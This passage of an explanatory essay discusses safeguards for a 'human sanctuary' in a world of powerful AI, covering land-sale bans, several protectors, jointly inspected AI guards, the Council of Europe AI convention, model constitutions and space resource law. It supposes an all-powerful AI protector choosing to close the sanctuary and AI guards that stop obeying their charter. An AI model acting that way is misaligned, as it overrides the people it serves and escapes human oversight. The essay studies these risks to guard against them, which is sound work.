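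A ban on selling land needs to cover all of the sanctuary's land. If each generation could sell 10% of what it had inherited, less than half would remain after seven generations. Residents could still leave, or sell music and furniture to outsiders. The protector should pay for emergencies such as a sick child's treatment, because the ban would stop parents from selling their land to pay for it themselves.

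If the founders could put only some of these safeguards in place, they should start with several protectors and jointly inspected guards. The other safeguards mostly help against neighbours, accidents and the residents' own mistakes, and none of them would stop a single all-powerful protector that had decided to close the sanctuary.

### What governments and companies have done

The detailed proposals for a human sanctuary have come from researchers and writers, while governments have agreed only on rules that relate to it indirectly. The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024)* requires its members to assess and reduce the risks of AI, and to give people effective remedies when AI violates their human rights. It covers public authorities and private organisations acting for them. These remedies could help people while courts can still enforce judgments against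 whoever runs the AI, but the treaty does not provide territory or guards for a time when courts can't.

AI companies have made some progress in getting systems to follow a written document. They train models on texts such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war. A sanctuary's guards would need to keep following their charter when their owner no longer wanted them to, which is much harder.

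Space law may matter more, because whoever takes the solar system's resources first could outgrow every other protector. In 2025 Forethought described the United States as very permissive towards private companies extracting resources in space. It is unclear which private uses would break the Outer Space Treaty, the main international agreement on the subject. Forethought suggests restricting large claims until countries agree how to share them, perhaps starting when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

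Such a rule would help keep several powers competing, so that they still had a reason to insure one another. But it could also keep heavy industry on Earth, where its waste heat would do the most harm. To protect a sanctuary, the rule would therefore need an exception for factories that moved off the planet, with limits on how much any one owner could build.
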